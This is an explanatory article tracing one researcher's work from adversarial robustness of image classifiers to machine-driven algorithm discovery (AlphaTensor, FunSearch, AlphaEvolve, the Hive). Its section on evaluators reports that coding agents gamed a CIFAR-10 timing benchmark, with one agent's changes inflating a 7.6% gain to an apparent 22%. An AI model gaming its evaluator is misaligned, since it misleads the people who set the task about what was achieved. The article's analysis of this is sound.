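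Even the adversarially trained network's robustness fell short of the limit by a factor of 12 for in-distribution perturbations and 50 for ordinary ones. The limit therefore can't be why these networks were so easy to fool, and it left a lot of room for better training.

Most of the gap between the limit and the networks' measured robustness comes from the generator. When the team measured distances between latent vectors instead of images, the limit was 0.016 for both datasets, and the networks' robustness was within a factor of about 2.5 to 6 of it. Converting to image distances made the limit six times looser for CIFAR-10 and 22 times looser for SVHN, because the limit must cover nearly the worst stretching the generator can do. If L were 6 for CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 2L would be larger than a typical image, and the 95% figure would be worthless for that dataset. The numerical limits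 are also estimates, based on 100 latent vectors and a gradient search that may have missed the greatest stretch.

### Do real images meet the conditions?

Real images may not come from a smooth generator, so Fawzi and colleagues added an error term to their limit on average robustness to allow for a generator that only approximates them. The term is the average distance generated images would have to move to match the distribution of real ones. If that distance is larger than the perturbations of interest, the limit is of no use.

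A more basic objection is that images of different kinds of object may be well separated, with few realistic images in between. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) developed this argument against similar theorems about data spread over spheres and cubes. They took human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist, and asked what the data must be like for such classifiers to be possible.

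Pal and colleagues proved that if a classifier is robust to perturbations of size ε, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region of volume at most C·e^(−nε). Here n is the number of entries in an image, C is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class, and inputs have norm at most 1. For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) and ε = 0.01, e^(−nε) is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. They call such data "concentrated", which is different from concentration of measure.

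Small volume alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues showed that one does exist if each class also lies mostly more than 2ε from the regions of the others. In one example on a high-dimensional sphere, they placed the first class within 0.1 of a point, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, and spread the second class evenly over the rest. A flat boundary that cuts the sphere at distance 0.1 from the point separates them. A perturbation of 0.01 can change the classification of only the outermost tenth of the first class and almost none of the second, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere is far from any given point.

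This doesn't refute the 2018 theorem, and Pal and colleagues say explicitly that their result doesn't invalidate the earlier ones. A generator with 100 latent dimensions and a finite L already produces images that occupy no volume in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The two results differ over the separation between classes. If there are two equally common classes and 90% of inputs are more than ε from a change of class, the 2018 theorem requires L to be at least about 8ε, so the generator must somewhere jump, or change the image very quickly, between one class and the other.

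That seems plausible for photographs of cats and lorries. Fawzi and colleagues noted that a generator with a separate function for each class counts as non-smooth. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists under their conditions, but they gave no general way to find it. They built one for data near a set of flat, low-dimensional surfaces and tested it on MNIST, but real data may not have that structure.

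Another objection is that the 2018 theorem covers any change in a classifier's answer, whether or not the new answer is wrong. It therefore applies even to a perfect classifier, whose answer changes wherever the true class does. With two equally common true classes, 95% of inputs would lie within 2L of an input that belongs to the other class, and a classifier would be correct to give the two inputs different answers.

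Fawzi and colleagues accepted that if images come from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions, small perturbations must fool people as well, on any task. They concluded that if people are in fact hard to fool, natural images don't come from such a generator. They also acknowledged that their limits concern the norm of a perturbation, not how visible it is.

Measuring the distance to an actual error instead avoids the objection. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several such results. With the Gaussian generator, if a classifier mislabels 1% of inputs, then at least 95% of inputs lie within 4L of a mislabeled one, by the isoperimetric inequality. Pal and colleagues also reply that such limits must be loose for real images, because people sometimes misread a badly written digit, yet small changes don't seem to fool them.

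The 2018 theorem is correct, but it is better evidence about what generators of natural images must be like than about whether robust vision is possible.

### What training achieved

As this theory developed, Fawzi also worked on making networks more robust. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still labels correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount. For CIFAR-10, that amount is usually 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, written 8/255. The standard method, adversarial training, searches for a damaging perturbation of each training image at every step. This is slow, and if the search is too short, the network learns to make the search fail without becoming robust.

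In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with Fawzi as joint first author, tried to get the benefit of adversarial training without searching for adversarial examples. They had found that adversarial training reduces the curvature of both the network's loss (its error score) and its decision boundary, and they proved limits that link the loss's curvature to robustness. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 at the image and must rise by 1 to change the answer. With no curvature, the boundary is 1 away. A curvature of 4 in the direction of the slope reduces that distance to 0.5, and a curvature of 12 reduces it to 0.33. Their method, curvature regularisation, penalises the difference between the loss's gradient at an image and its gradient a short step away.

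On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network had 0.0% accuracy on adversarial images. Twenty passes of curvature regularisation raised this to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. Lower curvature seems to account for most of the benefit of adversarial training, though the remaining gap could come from effects the theory leaves out or from poorly chosen settings. Curvature regularisation also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 94.6% to 83.1%.

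Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) took this approach further at DeepMind in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, with Fawzi as sixth of nine authors. For each training image, they searched for the nearby point where the loss differs most from a straight-line prediction, and penalised both that difference and the predicted rise. Together, these two quantities limit how much any allowed perturbation can raise the loss. Because training makes the loss nearly linear around each image, a short search is enough. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, their method reached 47.0% robust accuracy using two search steps, while adversarial training reached 39.7% using 30. Training took 7 hours, compared with 36 for adversarial training on the same 128 chips.

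The method failed at a perturbation size of 16/255, where its robust accuracy was about 6%, no better than that of the older methods. Qin and colleagues noticed that the perturbed images contained visible parts of objects from other classes, and suggested that this size was too large for a fair test. When a perturbation adds parts of another object, the image's true class may again be in doubt.

The other DeepMind project dealt with a shortage of data. One adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of nearly 100% on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 46% on new ones. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) split a classifier's error under attack into ordinary mistakes and changes in its answer when an image is altered slightly. Measuring these changes takes no labels, so they had an ordinary classifier guess labels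 for extra images and used those images for adversarial training. Fawzi was the fifth of six authors.

With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images, Uesato and colleagues' network reached 54.1% accuracy under a fairly weak attack, close to the 55.5% it reached with all the labels. They then added 200,000 images from web searches and set a new record under a much stronger attack. Only part of the gain came from the extra data. A network the same size as the previous record holder's beat the record by 0.8 percentage points, and the rest of the gain came after they made the network three times as deep. Using 500,000 web images made the results worse, probably because more of them were off-topic.

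| Method | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Comparison in the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature regularisation | 41.4% | 45.8%, adversarial training |
| Local linearisation | 52.8% | 49.8%, adversarial training |
| Unlabelled data | 56.3% | 52.6%, previous best |

The first row comes from a weaker attack than the other two. Under their stronger attack, Qin and colleagues measured 37.6% for the published curvature-regularised network and 45.5% for their own version.

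These successes are consistent with the 2018 limit, which for CIFAR-10 was that perturbations of up to 10% of an image's norm can fool a classifier on at least a quarter of images. Changing every pixel of a medium-brightness image by 8/255 amounts to about 6% of its norm, so high robust accuracy at 8/255 remains possible.

Researchers now compare networks mainly on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard at 8/255. A 2019 network that another group trained by nearly the same method as Uesato and colleagues scores 59.5%. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 70.7% for a 2023 network, which ranked only fifth in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), so the record is higher. Robust accuracy has risen by more than 11 percentage points since 2019. That is progress, but ordinary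 networks already classified about 96% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly in 2019.

Fawzi and his co-authors suggested in 2015 that a more robust classifier has learned a stronger concept. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), a study of robust ImageNet networks, argues that resistance to small perturbations does not by itself make a network sort images the way people do.

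## Searching for algorithms by machine

While working on robustness at DeepMind, Fawzi also researched how to have a computer search for new algorithms. He dates the start of this work to about May 2018. An early step was a 2019 paper he wrote with Hamza Fawzi, Omar Fawzi and Mateusz Malinowski. *Learning dynamic polynomial proofs* concerns proofs that a polynomial is never negative under given conditions. Many problems in optimisation and control reduce to proving this.

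Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ can each be 0 or 1, and at most one of them is 1, so the product of any two is zero. The aim is to prove that 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ ≥ 0. Both 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂ are at least zero, so their product is too, and it simplifies to 1 − x₁ − x₂. Multiplying this by 1 − x₃ and simplifying again completes the proof. The standard method considers all products up to a fixed length at once, without simplifying along the way. With n variables, this example needs products of n factors, which makes the calculation exponentially large.

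The four researchers trained an agent to choose each multiplication using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. After every step, a conventional solver found the best bound that followed from the inequalities collected so far. The agent's reward was the improvement in that bound, so it could learn without human proofs. On a standard problem about networks, it found better bounds than the usual method, with calculations several orders of magnitude smaller. *Automated Proof of Polynomial Inequalities via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar method.

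### AlphaTensor

Fawzi next turned to matrix multiplication, which accounts for much of the computation in neural networks and scientific software. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) introduced AlphaTensor in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. Fawzi is the first of the paper's 13 authors.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Let two two-by-two matrices have the entries a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ and b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄, numbered along the rows. The first entry of their product is c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the schoolbook method uses eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven. Two of his products are a₁(b₂ − b₄) and (a₁ + a₂)b₄. Their sum is a₁b₂ + a₂b₄, which is c₂, and each product is also used to calculate another entry.

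Strassen's method needs extra additions, but the matrix entries can themselves be blocks of numbers, and multiplying large blocks takes far more computation than adding them. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by splitting each into four blocks and using the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

AlphaTensor searches for such shortcuts by treating multiplication as a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of numbers. For 2 × 2 matrices, the table has 4 × 4 × 4 positions. Position (i, j, k) holds a 1 if aᵢbⱼ is part of cₖ and a 0 otherwise, so there are eight 1s. A simple term is a table built from three lists u, v and w, with uᵢvⱼwₖ at position (i, j, k). Each simple term stands for one multiplication. For Strassen's product a₁(b₂ − b₄), the lists are:

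- u = (1, 0, 0, 0), the combination of a's;
- v = (0, 1, 0, −1), the combination of b's;
- w = (0, 1, 0, 1), the entries of the answer that use the product, here c₂ and c₄.

Any set of R simple terms that adds up to the tensor gives a correct algorithm with R multiplications. Finding the smallest set is very hard, and nobody knew the minimum even for 3 × 3 matrices.

Fawzi and colleagues turned the search into a single-player game. The player starts with the tensor, chooses three lists on each move, and subtracts the simple term they make. The game ends when only zeros remain. The player loses one point per move, so Strassen's algorithm scores −7 and the schoolbook method −8. A player who runs out of moves loses more points, based on an estimate of how many terms are left. Reaching zero proves that the algorithm works for all matrices.

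AlphaTensor is an adaptation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. A neural network suggests moves and predicts the final score, while a tree search explores promising sequences. Most of the interesting cases have more than a trillion possible moves, so the network samples some of them. Splitting a tensor is hard, but building one from random lists is easy, so the team generated 5 million solved examples for training. They also let AlphaTensor play in about 100,000 coordinate systems, because a solution in any of them gives an algorithm for the original problem.

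AlphaTensor's best-known result is an algorithm that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications instead of 49. It works in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Larger matrices can be split into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and the saving compounds each time the algorithm is applied to smaller blocks. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns need six levels of splitting, which reduces the number of multiplications by about 22%, since (47/49)⁶ is about 0.78. Innovators Under 35 credited Fawzi's team with beating a 50-year-old record, but for 4 × 4 matrices this is true only modulo 2.

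With ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 different 4 × 4 algorithms with 49 multiplications, but none with fewer. It did improve on other sizes, for example by reducing the number of multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

In another experiment, closer to Fawzi's original idea of tailored algorithms, the team added the measured running time on a particular chip to the reward. The algorithms still used 49 multiplications and needed more additions than Strassen's, but they ran faster because the additions suited the way the compiler grouped operations. An algorithm tuned for an Nvidia graphics chip did less well on Google's own chip, and vice versa.

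AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's later code-writing system, has improved on several of these results. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported improvements for 14 matrix sizes. For 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, the system found an algorithm that uses 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen in that setting. The algorithm also works for real numbers, though its intermediate steps use complex ones. AlphaTensor could not have found it in its usual setting, which allowed only whole numbers from −2 to 2 in the lists that define an algorithm. Fawzi and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a fixed set of allowed numbers might exclude good algorithms. For 5 × 5 matrices, AlphaEvolve matched the 93 multiplications that other researchers had already reached.

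### FunSearch

AlphaTensor had taken specialists several years to develop, and a different kind of problem would have needed a new game and a newly trained agent. In his talk to Mindstone, Fawzi gave this as the reason for turning to large language models, which can write programs for many kinds of problems. He said that asking a model directly for a better algorithm didn't work because it returned either a known algorithm or a wrong one.

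FunSearch therefore runs every program the model writes and keeps only those that work. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, described the method, with Fawzi as last of 12 authors. The user supplies an evaluator and a simple starting program, usually with a fixed frame around the one function that FunSearch may change. The system then repeats a loop:

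1. It takes two programs from its store, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in order of score.
2. It asks the language model to write the next version in the series.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
4. If the program passes, it goes into the store with its score.

The store of programs is divided into separate "islands" so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. Every four hours, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island. The model doesn't learn during the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a fast model rather than a better, slower one, and generated about a million programs with it.

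Their main test was the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. Equivalently, no three points add up to zero in every coordinate modulo 3. With n = 2, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. If (2,2) were added, they would no longer form one, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3), which is zero modulo 3.

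The fixed frame added points one at a time and rejected any that would complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that set the order in which points were tried. Every program that ran therefore produced a valid cap set, and the evaluator counted its points. In dimension 8, which has 6,561 points, the largest previously known cap set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

Only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-point set. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) cites this as part of a "reproducibility crisis" and calls for researchers to report the full range of outcomes instead of the best one. Anyone can check the 512 points, so the low success rate doesn't put the discovery in doubt, but it does affect how many runs the method needs and how much can be learned from a failed search. At that rate, someone who made 35 runs would have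 about a 36% chance of missing the result.

FunSearch was more reliable on a related question, how fast the largest cap sets grow with n. Their size grows roughly like Cⁿ, and the best proven lower limit on C had been 2.2180. Every run beat it. The first program raised the limit to 2.2184, and the researchers noticed from its code that it divided the 12 coordinates into four groups of three. Rotating the coordinates within any one group left the solution unchanged. The researchers then restricted the search to solutions with that kind of symmetry, which made larger cases manageable and raised the limit to 2.2202. This is still far from the upper limit of 2.756. In his talk *FunSearch*, Omar Fawzi (2026) gave the same two results, 512 and 2.220, listed no later improvement, and described the maximum in dimension 8 as still unknown.

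FunSearch also produced programs for bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one by one and must go into as few equal-sized bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. If one bin has 12 units of space left and another has 45, an item of size 10 goes into the first and leaves a gap of 2 that may never be filled. The programs FunSearch found tended to use the fullest bin only when the fit was very tight, and otherwise put the item where it would leave a larger, more useful space.

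| Test data | Best fit, excess bins | FunSearch, excess bins |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark, smallest problems | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Standard benchmark, largest problems | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Simulated workloads, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Simulated workloads, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The percentages measure how far each rule exceeded a theoretical minimum. FunSearch had evolved its benchmark program only on small problems, so the large ones tested whether the program generalised. But the item sizes followed the same kind of pattern in training and testing, and best fit makes no assumptions about item sizes.

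### Fawzi and AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve extends FunSearch from evolving one short function to evolving whole files in any programming language. It uses stronger language models, needs thousands of samples instead of millions, and can take hours to evaluate a single program.

Fawzi's part in AlphaEvolve is poorly documented. The paper by Novikov and colleagues has 18 authors, and he isn't one of them. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), thanks him and about 60 others for "contributions, advice, and support" without specifying what each did. An early version of AlphaEvolve produced a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and by May 2025 the rule had been in use for more than a year. In his talk, Fawzi said this application used the same technology as FunSearch. That fits with early involvement, but he shouldn't get credit for AlphaEvolve's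 later results.

The approach is now widely available, so Hiverge has to offer more than the basic loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source systems of the same type, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Google Cloud has also made AlphaEvolve generally available to customers in fields including logistics and semiconductors.

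### The Hive and quantum chemistry

Hiverge's own version of the loop, the Hive, can change programs that span many files and test them on graphics chips. Fawzi told Mindstone that the Hive won first place in an Airbus competition to plan the loading and unloading of the Beluga, a cargo plane that carries aircraft parts. It began with a planner that did nothing, found simple rules within a few hours and ended with a much more elaborate strategy.

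In March 2026, Finger, Rapp and colleagues, with Fawzi as last author, published *Automated near-term quantum algorithm discovery for molecular ground states*, a study with the quantum computing company Quantinuum. They looked for better ways to calculate the lowest possible energy of a molecule. They aimed for an error of at most 1.6 thousandths of a hartree (1.6 mHa), the accuracy chemists need to predict reaction rates. The hartree is a unit of energy.

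These methods alternate between a quantum computer and an ordinary one. The quantum computer runs a circuit with adjustable settings and estimates the energy of the resulting state. The ordinary computer then changes the circuit to lower the energy. Each estimate takes a lot of computing resources, so it is better to need fewer of them. The two baselines build the circuit piece by piece. ADAPT-VQE adds the piece that seems likely to lower the energy fastest, while QEB-ADAPT-VQE tries the ten most promising pieces and keeps the best. The Hive evolved the program that chooses the pieces and their settings, producing a different program for each molecule.

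| Molecule | Qubits | Circuit evaluations with the Hive's program | Comparison with the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium hydride (LiH) | 12 | a few hundred | fewer by orders of magnitude |
| Water (H₂O) | 14 | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 10 times fewer than ADAPT-VQE, 100 times fewer than QEB-ADAPT-VQE |
| Fluorine (F₂) | 20 | a few hundred | far fewer than either |

These figures come from simulations on ordinary computers. For water with stretched bonds, the baselines often missed the accuracy target, so the comparison covers only the cases where they reached it. The Hive's programs also worked at bond lengths not used in the search. The counts leave out the computation needed for the search, which Finger and colleagues call computationally intensive. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how often people can reuse a program, and the researchers left a full study of this for later.

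The team also ran the LiH circuit on Quantinuum's H2-1 quantum computer at one bond length. The energy was off by 3.1 mHa, with a statistical uncertainty of 3.4 mHa. The true error could therefore be within the 1.6 mHa target or four times as large, so the run doesn't show that the circuit met the target. Simulations suggest that it would reliably meet it on a machine with error rates about 100 times lower.

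All three molecules are small enough for an ordinary computer to find the exact answer, so the team could measure the errors. The researchers don't expect this family of methods to scale to large molecules. The study therefore tested algorithm discovery and produced no new chemistry.

It is also hard to tell how much the Hive discovered by itself. Finger and colleagues call the search autonomous, but the sample prompt for water lists techniques to try. One is to adjust only the newest setting at each step and revisit the others occasionally, with a note that this cuts evaluations by about 80%. Another is to give lower scores to pieces that connect distant qubits. The final programs use related ideas, and Finger and colleagues trace several of these ideas to earlier research. The Hive may have mainly selected, combined and tuned known techniques, which can still be very valuable.

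### Readable code or neural networks

Fawzi argues for algorithm discovery because he prefers tailored algorithms and readable code. A trained neural network can also adapt to one user's data, but it is harder to inspect and often needs special hardware. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) made the same argument about bin packing in *FunSearch*, a post for general readers.

The best evidence that readable code is useful comes from what people have done with it. The cap set researchers found a symmetry by reading the code and used it to get a better result. Finger and colleagues switched on the LiH program's components one by one and learned that a good ranking of the pieces was enough at shorter bond lengths, but that the longest one they tested also needed a final adjustment of all the settings. Novikov and colleagues chose AlphaEvolve over reinforcement learning for Google's data centres partly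 because engineers could understand and debug the result, a formula of a few lines. The formula also performed better, and it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average.

In these cases, however, much of the safety comes from the code that people wrote around the evolved part, and readability alone would not guarantee it. The data-centre formula only ranks machines that another program has already approved, and the cap set function could not produce an invalid set.

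A program tailored to a company's current problems may do badly when those problems change, much as a classifier can fail on images unlike its training data. Fawzi studied that kind of failure in his early research, but the published tests of FunSearch and the Hive mostly use new cases similar to the old ones.

In the same 2025 talk, Fawzi said that coding agents were good at websites and apps but not at the core algorithms that businesses depend on. Some evidence supported this at the time. When Novikov and colleagues removed the evolutionary search from AlphaEvolve and kept asking the model to improve the same starting program, the results were clearly worse.

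By July 2026 the remark was out of date as a general claim. The research group Fulcrum asked three coding agents to beat one of Hiverge's own records, which was training a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 1.98 seconds on a single chip. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it. Claude Fable 5 cut the time by 7.6%, mainly by starting the training on smaller versions of the images. This technique was common for larger photographs, but no earlier public record on CIFAR-10 had used it. The result covers only one task, so it doesn't establish how good agents are at algorithms in general.

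### Reliance on the evaluator

Claude Fable 5's score in Fulcrum's test suggested a 22% improvement, almost three times the real one. The difference was mostly due to specification gaming, as some of the model's changes lowered the measured time without making the training itself more efficient. Fulcrum found the true figure only by auditing the program, removing those changes and timing it again. The other two models also gamed the test, though less persistently.

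Every system in this work depends on an evaluator, but some evaluators are much harder to game than others. In AlphaTensor's basic game, the score is the number of multiplications in an algorithm that is certain to be correct. A cap set's score is its number of points, and anyone can check that no three lie on a line. Running time depends on what is timed and on the state of the machine, and a simulated workload may differ from the real one. In these cases, a program can score well for reasons that don't help the person who set the task.

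Fawzi and Romera Paredes described FunSearch's evaluator as a guard against the language model's false statements. It rejects programs that give invalid answers, but it cannot detect when the score leaves out something important. A stronger search can make this worse because it is more likely to find programs that score well because of that omission. Similarly, a search for adversarial perturbations finds inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

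Writing a good evaluator can therefore be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. Peran and colleagues note that the successes so far are mostly on problems where solutions can be evaluated quickly and reliably, and recommend that researchers publish their evaluators so that others can test them. For a company like Hiverge, whose customers bring problems with no agreed measure of success, checking the evaluator may take as much expertise as writing the algorithm once did.
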